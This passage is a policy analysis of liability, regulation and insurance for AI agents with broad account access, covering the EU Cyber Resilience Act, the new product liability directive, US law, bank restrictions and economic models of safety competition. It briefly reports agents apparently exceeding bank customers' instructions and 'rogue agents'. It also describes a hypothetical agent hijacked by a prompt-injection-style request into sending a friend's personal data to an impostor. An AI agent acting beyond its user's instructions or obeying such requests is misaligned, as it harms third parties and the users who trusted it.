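The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers product security, whether or not the product handles personal data. Manufacturers must sell products that are secure by default, limit the ways an attacker could get in, and process only the data needed for their intended purpose. They must also fix security flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

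The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A company that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

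The act probably covers many agents, but not all. The law firm CMS says it covers any software or hardware product, together with the product's "remote data processing" solutions, and Lewis Silkin, another firm, says it can cover standalone apps. If an agent app cannot work without its maker's cloud, the act would therefore seem to cover that part of the cloud too. It is less clear whether the act covers an agent that people use only through a website. According to the law firm Noerr, the Commission's July 2026 guidance addresses which online services fall within the act, but that guidance is not binding. The act largely exempts free software that nobody sells, which could leave out some of the agents with the broadest access.

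Even when the law clearly covers an agent, "secure by default" need not mean low access, because the duty depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Anthropic, for example, could argue that having a second model check every command makes broad access secure enough, and its test results would support this. The law also requires processing only necessary data, but what is necessary depends on the purpose, as it does under Article 25.

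The act may also weaken the case for low-access agents by reducing ΔL, the expected loss they prevent. If better security cuts the broad-access agent's expected loss from $30 a month to $18, and the low-access agent's from $10 to $6, ΔL falls from $20 to $12. Both products are then safer, but buyers have less reason to choose the low-access one.

The reporting duty could raise θ if companies told their customers about attacks they would otherwise have kept quiet. A prompt injection that hijacked an agent might well count as an exploited flaw. Robb's keyboard sale probably would not, because nobody attacked Muse.

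Small firms face the largest costs relative to their sales, because they have to assess risks, keep technical records and promise years of security updates however little they sell. The Commission's guidance includes 67 practical examples and focuses particularly on small companies, and the act exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. A start-up with a narrow agent has fewer connections to secure than Meta does, but it also has far fewer customers to spread the cost over.

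### Advice written for agents

Official advice comes closer than any of these laws to explicitly recommending low-access agents. The clearest example is the six national cyber security agencies' warning against broad access. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for public comment on how to secure agents, including how to limit their access. In February, it proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do.

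None of this advice is binding, and consumers choosing an agent are unlikely to read it. It could still affect the market, because large companies often write government security advice into their contracts, and courts might consider it when deciding whether a seller was careless. Shared standards for narrow, short-lived credentials would also save small sellers from negotiating separately with every email service and bank. But they add a cost when large customers demand an audit to prove that the seller follows them.

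## Liability and insurance for what agents do

Standards and default settings are meant to prevent harm. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, applies after harm occurs, but a seller that expects to pay also has a reason to prevent it.

### How liability changes the choice

In the invented example, a low-access agent would prevent $20 of harm a month, but the buyer notices only $6 of it. Because the low-access agent also means $8 of lost tasks and effort, the buyer chooses broad access. Charging the broad-access seller for the $8 of harm that falls on other people is enough to reverse that choice.

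Sellers will never pay for all of the harm, because some victims don't find out what happened, don't sue or can't prove their case. Let r be the share of the $8 that the seller ends up paying. The buyer then chooses low access if

6 > 8 − 8r

so r has to exceed only a quarter. But if the broad-access seller also earns $5 a month from each user's data and cuts its price by that much, the right-hand side becomes 13 − 8r, and r has to exceed 87.5%. Courts are unlikely to catch that much of the harm.

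The law could hold buyers liable instead. If they had to pay for harm to others as well as their own losses, s would rise from 0.6 to 1. A buyer who notices half of the risk would then value the added safety at $10, which is more than the $8. But a buyer who notices only 30% would value it at $6 and keep the broad-access agent. A seller with millions of users can see how often accidents happen, so holding the seller liable depends less on people's ability to imagine the risk.

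If the seller had to pay for all losses, including the buyer's own, the price gap would equal ΔL and the buyer's condition would match society's. But fully compensated buyers would have less reason to be careful, for example before tapping "always allow".

Price matters less for an agent like Muse, which is free for most uses. Meta would probably absorb the cost of claims at first, but it could then save money by limiting Muse's access whenever doing so cost less than the claims.

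### An address given to a stranger

Suppose Anna lets her agent answer email without her approval. A stranger posing as a delivery firm asks for the address and phone number of her friend Ben, who has never used the agent. The agent finds both in an old message and sends them. The stranger uses them to break into Ben's accounts, takes €3,000 and deletes his family photos.

Ben also has no contract with the agent's seller, so the seller's terms don't bind him. But if Anna has to pay Ben, she may be unable to recover the money from the seller, because software terms commonly cap what the seller owes and make users responsible for activity in their accounts.

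Banks can also leave losses with the user. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). American federal rules protect customers from most unauthorised transfers, but a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the login to whoever made it. The rules are less clear about an agent that ignores its instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents appeared to exceed bank customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

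To win a negligence claim, Ben would have to show that Anna or the seller failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his loss. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what others do. If nearly every email agent can read the whole mailbox and send messages, a seller whose agent does the same will look careful enough. Courts can hold a seller liable for ignoring a known fault, but negligence law gives sellers little reason to take less access than their competitors. Many courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant.

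Under product liability, Ben would have to show only that the agent was defective and that the defect caused his loss, not that anyone had been careless. This is the part of the law that is changing most in Europe.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. It also covers free products that a business supplies commercially. The developer and any company that sells the product under its own name are liable. A victim can also claim from the maker of a defective component, which could include the company that supplies an agent's language model. ActuIA notes that the seller cannot use a contract term to escape a victim's claim.

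But the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage. If Ben could prove that a defect in the agent caused his losses, he would probably get the following.

| Ben's loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| A stranger learns his address | None for the privacy breach alone |
| €3,000 taken from his account | None, if the court treats it as purely financial loss |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, unless he can restore them at no cost |
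| Deleted files that he also used for work | None |
| Anxiety | Yes, if doctors recognise it as damage to his health |

The directive therefore mostly leaves out the two harms most typical of agents, leaked data and lost money. Ben could still seek compensation under the GDPR from a company that mishandled his data, for distress as well as financial loss, but he would have to prove that the company broke that law.

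He would also have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The directive would help him, because under it a warning does not excuse an unsafe product. Sellers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration, which might cover a user who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A security weakness can count as a defect, so vulnerability to some prompt injections may qualify.

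However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so Ben could not win just by pointing to a low-access agent that would have kept his address private. He would have to persuade the court that people can expect any email agent not to send a friend's address to a stranger. That seems a reasonable expectation, but a company could reply that Anna had asked for an agent that answers her mail.

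The rules on evidence are more generous to victims. Once Ben shows that his claim is plausible, the seller has to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage, which gives the Cyber Resilience Act's duties more force. It can do so too if a defect is likely but too technically difficult to prove, so Ben would not need to explain how a language model works. A seller that keeps no record of its users' conversations would have little evidence to disclose or to defend itself with.

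The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Member states have to bring it into national law by that day, but many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so for a while Ben's rights may depend on where he lives.

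Agents already on sale stay under the old rules until their makers substantially modify them. An update that lets a drafting agent send messages could count as a substantial modification if it adds a risk that the maker did not foresee in its original assessment, so extra access could bring extra liability. The directive does not cover free open-source agents that nobody supplies commercially, however much access they take.

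The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the new law to cover testing and development as well. That would fill a gap, because product liability is poorly suited to an agent that causes harm before anyone sells it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the related problem of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and deploy an AI system.

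### American law and early rulings

Liability in the United States comes mostly from state law. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has stopped anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove their case.

Nearly every US state has also adopted a uniform law under which electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. If an American's agent sold a keyboard without their knowledge, as Matt Robb's did, they might therefore have to honour the sale.

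Courts have ruled on chatbots more often than on agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling involved about 800 Canadian dollars and does not bind other courts. The dispute was between a company and its own customer over the company's own chatbot, whereas the agent Anna used belongs to neither her nor Ben and harmed someone outside the contract.

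In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue the makers of defective AI systems under federal product liability rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a later bipartisan push to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse. Its supporters were mainly concerned with cyberattacks by rogue agents, not leaked addresses. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

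### Banks that limit access themselves

Banks offer one example of how companies respond when they expect trouble from an agent's mistakes. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan blocks outside agents that log in with customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. This kind of sharing can let an agent see a balance without holding a password that would also let it move money.

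The German bank Scalable Capital went further in August 2026 and let ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. Customers got much of the usefulness, while the bank withheld the most dangerous access.

Liability is probably not the only reason for these limits. JPMorgan's chief executive said the bank was building its own tools, so it may also prefer that its customers not use Meta's. But the cases show that the company holding an account can limit an agent's access even when the agent's seller does not want to limit it.

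Meta is developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, a company that makes customer service AI. It would let a personal agent identify itself to a business and show that it has its user's permission. If the standard works, it should also make it easier to trace which agent did what.

### Why competing firms might invest in safety

Tsoy formally models how sellers respond to the cost of accidents when several firms build competing products on one company's language model. The paper's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice.

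The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over its fee. Each firm next decides how much safety work to add, and finally they all choose how much to sell. Every company looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model from the last step backwards. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much accidents cost the firm through fines and lost reputation. The firm's own safety work is k, and the provider's is n. The parameter ρ is below 1 because the provider's general training suits each firm's needs less well. The parameter β determines how quickly accidents fall as safety work increases.

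A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It counts the profit it gains but not the profit they lose. Competing firms therefore tend to spend more on safety than they would if they wanted to maximise the industry's total profit. While the firms do some of the safety work themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the ratio between the two levels is

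((2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. If γ is 0.5 and β is 1, two firms aim for 15% more safety than would be best for their joint profit, and five firms aim for 53% more.

More competition can still lead firms to aim for less safety. Each firm sells less as more rivals enter, so it saves less by preventing accidents. With the same numbers, the level of safety that firms aim for is about 17% lower with five firms than with two.

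The provider's training makes every firm's product safer, but the provider receives only part of the benefit in fees. If bargaining gives it half of the gain, it will ignore the other half when deciding how much to spend on training. The firms would be better off paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

In the model, when β is 1, the safety level that firms choose rises with the square root of b. If liability is so weak that a firm bears only a quarter of the harm it causes, the firm would aim for half as much safety as one that bears all of it.

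Tsoy finds that how the law splits an existing liability between the firm and the provider changes neither their safety spending nor their profits, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Adding new liability usually increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly lowers profits and can reduce safety spending.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that safety work never makes the product less useful. The second assumption is reasonable for training an agent not to reveal addresses, but not for removing its permission to send email. A safety measure that drives customers away no longer helps a firm win them from its rivals. A firm that can prevent accidents with or without reducing access will probably try training or an automatic checker first, as Anthropic did with auto mode. The model therefore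 gives reason to expect that liability will produce safer agents, but not necessarily agents with less access.

### When being first is the prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which competition looks worse. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. The first to succeed gets an enormous reward, but an unsafe system could be catastrophic for everyone.

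As more firms join the race to build AGI, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm would suffer anyway from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

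Limiting resources such as computing power could make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when there are many firms. With few firms it lowers the risk, because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

The two models differ mainly in who suffers from an accident. In Tsoy's model, the firm whose product fails suffers, so being safer gives a firm an advantage. In the race model, caution may only let a less careful rival win. Everyday agents seem closer to Tsoy's case, since Meta took most of the blame for Muse's mistakes. But being early also has some advantage, because an agent that has learned its user's habits is harder to leave, and Meta did launch Muse before its confidential version was ready.

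In the race model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution also leads its rivals to slow down. A seller of low-access agents can't count on a similar response, because its restraint would leave more customers for broad-access rivals, who would have little reason to reduce their own access.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurance can turn the distant possibility of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $4 a month in claims for each user of a broad-access agent and $1 for each user of a low-access one. If sellers pass their premiums on to buyers, the $3 difference cuts the buyer's cost of choosing low access from $8 to $5, which is less than the $6 of safety benefit the buyer notices. An insurer can also act as a kind of private regulator by refusing to cover companies that take too few precautions.

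The best precedent is insurance against cyberattacks. In the 2010s, insurers competed hard for customers and often asked few questions about security. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses in 2020 and 2021. In response, insurers raised prices and began to require measures such as secure backups and two-step login, especially for remote access and administrators' accounts.

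Insurers' results improved soon afterwards, but this is weak evidence that the new requirements prevented attacks. Claims on standalone American cyber policies fell from roughly two-thirds of premiums in 2021 to less than half in 2022. Higher prices alone could have caused this, since a 50% price rise with unchanged claims would cut a ratio of 66% to 44%. Ransom payments were also unusually low in 2022, then passed $1 billion in 2023, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis.

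The evidence on two-step login itself is better. Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that it cut the risk of an account takeover by more than 99%. That same year, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' security questionnaires with their claims and found that companies that used two-step login throughout were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Both findings could be right, because a criminal who can't get into one account may find another way into the company. Controls on accounts with special privileges did better than two-step login in Marsh McLennan's comparison. This is encouraging for low-access agents, though companies with such controls are probably more careful in other ways too.

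Insurers don't always check what customers tell them. In 2022, Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of a manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had said it used two-step login, but Travelers found that the login protected only the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that relied on a seller's description of its agent could also discover only after a loss that the description was wrong. This is another reason to have the issuer of the agent's credential confirm the agent's limits.

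### How insurers treat AI

Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of business insurance. A company that loses cover for its agents has a reason to use them cautiously, but if the exclusion treats every agent alike, the company gets no insurance benefit from choosing an agent with less access.

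Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, pairs its policies with a standard called AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must pass an audit and tests of its agent's security, safety and reliability, among other things. The standard includes controls on which tools an agent can call, so it comes closer to measuring access than the general security reports that corporate buyers already request.

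Like a SOC 2 report, though, such a certificate does not require low access. Insurers' harder problem is that they have few past claims to judge from. Cyber insurers needed years of losses to learn which precautions to demand, and agents change much faster than office networks. Until they have better data, insurers may find an agent's access useful in setting prices, because it limits the largest possible loss even when nobody knows how likely that loss is.

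### Losses that nobody collects

Many losses from agents are too small to be worth a lawsuit. If an agent wastes $40 worth of time for each of 10,000 people, the total loss is $400,000, but no single victim will hire a lawyer. The new European rules help a little by dropping the €500 deduction for property damage, and EU law lets organisations bring some claims on behalf of groups. Neither helps people who never learn that an agent leaked their data.

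Even a victim who finds out about a leak may not be able to show where it came from. Ben's address might also be in an old data breach, a shop's records and several friends' phones. The directive's presumptions help claimants when a product is complicated, but Ben still has to connect his loss to Anna's agent, and he may not know she has one.

A small seller may also be unable to pay for the harm its agent causes. Suppose a start-up has $2 million and a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the owners can lose only the $2 million, so their expected loss is $20,000. They bear 4% of the risk and can undercut a more careful rival. Compulsory insurance would make them pay for the rest in advance, much as it does for drivers. The European directive does not require insurance, but it allows countries to set up compensation funds for victims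 of insolvent companies.

The largest losses may be too big even for insurers, because one flaw in a popular agent could affect all of its users on the same day. Insurers can cover thousands of unrelated losses much more easily than thousands that happen at once. If 10 million people lost $500 each, the total would be $5 billion, about a third of global cyber insurance premiums in 2024. If each agent could spend no more than $20 without approval, the same flaw would cost at most $200 million, which insurers could cover.
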